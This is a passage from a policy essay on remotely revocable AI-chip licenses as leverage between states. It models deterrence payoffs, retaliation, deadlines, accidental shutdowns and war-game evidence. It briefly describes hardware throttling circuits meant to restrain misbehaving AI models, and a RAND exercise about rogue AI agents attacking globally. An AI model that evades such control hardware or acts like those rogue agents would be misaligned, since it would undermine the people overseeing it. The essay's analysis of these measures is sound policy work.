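| Uncertainty about who attacked | The authority refuses openly |
| Too many sites to hit | A refusal affects every locked chip |
| An attack may fail, or the target may rebuild | The chips stop, unless the state breaks the lock |
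| A nuclear-armed target may retaliate | Very little |

Regular renewals would also help with what Wildeford and Delaney call salami slicing, in which a rival expands so gradually that no single step seems to justify an attack. The authority has to make a decision at every renewal anyway, and it can demand an inspection first. If the state turns the inspectors away, the authority can refuse renewal on that ground alone, without proving that the state is building something dangerous.

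A lock could become more useful as data centers get harder to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as people.) A working lock would give governments something to try before missiles. But a state that can protect its data centers from saboteurs is probably also good at breaking locks. If it broke this one, the authority would lose its mildest option and have to back down or choose a more violent one.

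### Ways a state could retaliate or act first

MAIM depends on each side being able to sabotage the other. License locks would be one-sided, because American companies design most of the advanced AI chips that other countries import. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman describes remote disabling as an "enormous transfer of power" to the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss off-switches that rivals would control jointly, but they propose chips that need periodic authorization as a defense against smuggling. If the United States refused to renew a state's licenses, and that state couldn't disable American chips in return, it would have to respond in some other way.

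The least dangerous response is to stockpile. When the United States moved in May 2020 to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from foreign chipmakers that used American technology, it allowed 120 days for chips already in production. Huawei used the time to stockpile chips. A state that expected to lose its licenses could likewise stockpile unlocked chips and as much allowance as the lock let it store.

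China could also restrict minerals. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and missiles. In April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for seven of them in response to American tariffs, and the next month a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago plant for a week. In late May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction about six weeks later as part of a deal that also covered rare earths. The episode shows that an authority can find a technology cut-off too damaging to keep up, though minerals may not have decided the outcome alone, because the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs.

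The licensing system would be a target, because allies who lost their renewals in an attack on it would press the authority to settle. A state could also seize foreign property on its territory, as Russia did with leased aircraft. It would do best to seize any rented data centers before the provider closed the state's accounts.

Force is the least likely response to revocation, but the most dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can answer any threat to its most important interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. This limits what an authority can demand. A threat of nuclear war over the size of a training run would be hard to believe, but less so if the government making it thought its survival was at stake.

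Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, studies preventive attacks, which states make to weaken a rival before it becomes too strong. He argues that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly expected a cut-off to leave it defenseless might therefore attack over chips it could have managed without.

Mueller also points out that a low chance of success deters an attacker only if the attempt has some downside. Refusing a license has almost no immediate downside for an authority, so a state can't count on deterring a refusal by showing that it can break the lock. The state therefore also has a reason to threaten retaliation.

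A cut-off does not always lead to escalation. Russia mostly responded to losing Starlink with substitutes and false registrations, but it was already at war with Ukraine, so this is weak evidence about chips.

### The conditions for a threat to work

A threat to withhold licenses has to pass two tests. The state must expect to lose more by defying the authority than by complying, and the authority must expect to gain more by acting than it would lose. If $L$ is the state's loss from a cut-off, $p$ is the chance it sees of the authority acting, and $C$ is the cost of complying, the first condition is

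$$pL > C$$

If $G$ is the authority's gain from acting, $R$ is the damage from retaliation and $T$ is lost trade, the second is

$$G > R + T$$

Suppose a state's AI computing is worth $200 billion to it over a dispute. The authority demands that the state limit its training runs, and complying would cost the state $50 billion. The state sees a 50% chance that the authority would carry out its threat to disable the chips. Each dollar the state loses is worth 50 cents to the authority. Retaliation would cost the authority $40 billion, and lost trade would cost it another $20 billion.

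| | State keeps 20% of its capability | State keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|
| State's loss if cut off | $160 billion | $80 billion |
| Expected loss from defiance | $80 billion | $40 billion |
| Cost of complying | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Authority's gain from acting | $80 billion | $40 billion |
| Retaliation and lost trade | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Result | State complies | State refuses, and the authority does better not to act |

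With these numbers, the authority would lose by cutting off the chips if the state retained 40% or more of its capability. A state that retained 45% would still comply if it believed there was a 50% chance of a cut-off, but the authority would be bluffing. If the state realized this, $p$ would fall to almost zero and the threat would fail.

A Gulf importer that would keep only 5% of its computing power is well within the range where the threat works. China is probably outside it, because even a large reopening of trade would make only about a quarter of its computing power revocable after three years.

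The state must also believe that complying will protect it. If $q$ is the chance that the authority withholds licenses anyway, the first condition becomes

$$(p - q)L > C$$

Suppose the state that keeps 20% thinks there is a 25% chance of this. Complying then saves it only $(0.5 - 0.25) \times 160 = 40$ billion dollars, which is less than the 50 billion dollars it would give up. An authority that keeps adding demands can therefore make its threat fail even against a very dependent state.

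Real governments don't have these numbers, and domestic politics can override them. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American government might refuse to give in to Chinese threats because settling would look weak, even if it was in the government's interest. Any government that received an ultimatum about its chips could do the same.

In estimating the odds for MAIM, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's judgment and concern sabotage rather than chip licenses, but they show that a threat is much less likely to work when it depends on several uncertain steps.

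### Expiry dates as warnings and as deadlines

When a license has an expiry date, both governments know how long they have to reach an agreement, but the state holding the chips also knows how long it has to use them in an attack or to take by force what it is about to lose.

In the best-known example of this danger, the United States froze Japan's assets in July 1941, which soon cut off the American oil on which Japan depended. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years, and every month of waiting left its navy with less fuel for a war. It attacked Pearl Harbor in December and then seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The embargo was not the only cause, since Japan was already fighting in China. Japan could also capture the oil it lacked, whereas a state that captured Taiwan's chip factories would still need foreign suppliers to keep them running. But a state whose allowance of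 chip use was shrinking would face the same pressure to act early.

If a state has $T$ days of allowance left and an attack would take $w$ days to prepare, diplomats have only

$$T - w$$

days before it must decide whether to begin. Suppose that the state is considering a cyberattack on the licensing system that would take ten days. With 14 days of allowance, it must decide within four. With 61-day licenses and one spare per chip, it can have as many as 122 days of allowance, which leaves 112 days for talks. The longer period also gives its engineers more time to break the lock. That makes a hasty attack less likely, but it also weakens the threat.

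A hidden off command sets no deadline, but the state could lose its chips at any moment and would have reason to treat any strange signal or failure as the start of an attack. Mazarr warns that MAIM could become "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" for a similar reason, because each side would watch the other's AI projects obsessively without knowing when the danger had arrived. Wildeford and Delaney add that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A refusal to renew sends nothing into the other state, so that state's government is less likely to mistake the refusal for such an attack.

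The authority may also feel pressure to act early. Kellerman expects American leverage to fade if China develops good alternatives to NVIDIA's chips. An official who thought the lock would be useless in five years might want to use it over a dispute that could otherwise have waited.

### Mistaken and accidental shutdowns

An authority will sometimes refuse the wrong state. Suppose that 20 governments hold locked chips and one of them breaks the terms in a given year. If the authority's analysts catch a violator 90% of the time and wrongly accuse a compliant government 5% of the time, the expected number of correct accusations is 0.9 and the expected number of false ones is

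$$19 \times 0.05 = 0.95$$

More than half of the refusals would then fall on governments that had kept their word. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that poor information is also a problem for MAIM. Inspections would reduce the errors, but an authority is most likely to have to guess when a state has shut the inspectors out.

Chips can also stop by accident. A failure in the authority's computers would look the same from inside the data center as a refusal, since no licenses would arrive in either case. In Petrie's embedded design, a power failure also erases the chips' allowances. If a blackout hit a large data center during a dispute, the state would have to ask its adversary for new licenses before it could restart the chips, and it might suspect that adversary of causing the blackout.

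If 100,000 chips stopped working on the same morning, officials would need to establish the cause before responding. Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, faced a similar problem and said that finding out who was responsible was one of their main needs.

The authority could make accidents easier to recognize by sending a signed notice whenever it refused a license on purpose. A state that received neither a license nor a notice would then have reason to suspect a technical fault. This would work only if the state believed that the authority always sent its notices.

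### The reaction of other buyers

Customers who had never expected to lose their chips would reconsider after seeing another customer lose theirs. If an unlocked chip costs the same and is 90% as good, a buyer will accept at most a 10% risk of having its chips disabled. It would therefore switch if another customer's loss raised its estimate of that risk from 2% to 15%.

These lost sales belong in $T$, along with lost trade with the target. In the example above, the authority gained a net $20 billion by acting against the state that kept 20% of its capability. If other buyers canceled more than $20 billion of orders that the authority had not expected to lose, it would have done better not to act.

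Renewing licenses for a government that had openly broken the terms would also do harm, because other governments would learn that they could break them too. The authority would probably lose the fewest customers by refusing renewal only for reasons it had published in advance, and only after a finding that other governments could check. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models did not meet that standard, because the government never published its legal basis.

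### Measures that might lower the risk

#### Slowing the chips down

An authority could begin by slowing the chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that limit a chip's memory system, for example by shrinking its cache (a small, fast store of frequently used data) or delaying the cache's responses. In a simulation of NVIDIA's A100 running operations typical of language models, cutting a resource to one-eighth of its normal level reduced performance by as much as 80%. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

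Ma and Forzani designed these circuits mainly to restrain misbehaving AI models. They allow for a human adversary who physically possesses the chip, but assume that nobody can alter its circuits. A state's laboratory would certainly try to alter them. They also acknowledge that an adversary may try to block a trigger sent from outside, so in a sealed data center the speed limit would have to be part of the license.

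An authority also could not use these limits to slow only military work, because a hospital's chatbot and an army's planning tool both have to read a request and then write an answer. In the simulation, a smaller cache greatly slowed the first stage but had almost no effect on the second, while slower cache replies mainly slowed the second.

The main drawback of a milder penalty is that it is a weaker threat. If the authority ran the locked chips at half speed, the state that keeps 20% of its capability would lose $80 billion instead of $160 billion. Its expected loss would be $40 billion, less than the cost of complying. A slowdown would work better as a first step before a full refusal. Delaney makes this argument about MAIM, where limited early attacks could show how seriously a government took the matter and leave time to negotiate. But a slowdown would also give the state early warning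 to start stockpiling.

#### Advance notice

Notice gives diplomats time, and the authority can extend that time without granting a large allowance. It could move the deadline back a week at a time by issuing one-week licenses while talks continued. The state would never be more than about a week from a shutdown, but it would have little reason to attack while renewals kept arriving. Repeated extensions would, however, make it harder to persuade anyone that a later deadline was final.

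#### Exemptions for civilian services

Hendrycks and colleagues would not target consumer AI services. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centers built away from critical infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. The equivalent for license locks would be emergency licenses for essential services.

However, the state could move exempt chips to other work. If the authority exempted chips that provided another 20% of the state's capability in the example, the state would keep 40% in total. The authority's gain from acting would then fall to $60 billion, equal to the cost of acting. Exemptions for essential services would have to be much smaller than 20% for the threat to remain credible.

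#### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. The channel could be very useful if chips were shut down by accident, because the authority could say within minutes that its servers had failed and when it expected to fix them.

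A communication channel between the two governments helps only if both are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If the governments agreed beforehand on what each would send after a shutdown, such as a log of the licenses issued that week, the exchange would depend less on whether officials wanted to talk at the time. They could also agree on which conduct would lead to a license being refused. Such talks would do little to prevent conflict over a deliberate shutdown that both governments already understood.

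#### Giving up the threat

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while protecting their own systems and staying roughly even in AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also recommend making AI systems more resilient instead of trying to slow anyone down. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that states can't trust a rival's promises about superintelligence, and that Russia, for example, would find little comfort in an American promise to use it peacefully.

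License locks are one way to make a promise of restraint believable, because an authority that hands over a year's allowance cannot use the lock to disable the chips during that year. It also gives up most of its leverage for the year, which is reasonable if it fears a war more than it fears what the state will do with the chips.

### Evidence that could settle the matter without a crisis

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by turning on the other, although both would gain from cooperating. In the model, the two sides sabotage each other, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes this outcome less stable. Adding shared dangers, such as AI that nobody can control, can make cooperation worthwhile. These results depend on the assumed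 payoffs, and the model can't show which payoffs real leaders believe in.

War games offer closer evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, run six times, in which participants advised an American president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response. Advice also depended on how much time participants thought they had. These results support Mueller's point about beliefs, but the exercise did not involve revocable chips.

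A useful series would give some teams locked chips and others unlocked ones, and would also vary the warning time and the state's retained capability. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a study of cyber strategy from a Washington think tank, similarly recommends exercises that vary warning time and escalation risk. The organizers would need many more than six games. Suppose that 30% of games without locks ended in an attack and 15% of those with locks did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about

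$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.3 - 0.15)^2} \approx 118$$

games of each kind. Players who risk nothing may also be bolder than real officials, so the comparison between the two groups would be more reliable than the share of attacks in either.

Past economic sanctions involved real stakes, but the recorded cases are a biased sample. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 115 cases in 1997 and accepted only five of the 40 successes that an earlier study had counted. Both counts leave out most cases in which the threat alone succeeded and no sanction was imposed. To correct this bias, researchers would also need records of private warnings, including those after which the target gave way.

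Accidental shutdowns are the easiest part to test. A friendly government could move essential work out of one of its data centers, then let the authority stop renewals there on a date unknown to the operators. Observers would record how long the operators took to find the cause, whom they blamed at first, and whether they got the right answer through the incident channel. If the operators needed three days to rule out an attack, chips that stop after two days without renewal would be a poor choice for a state that already expects an attack.
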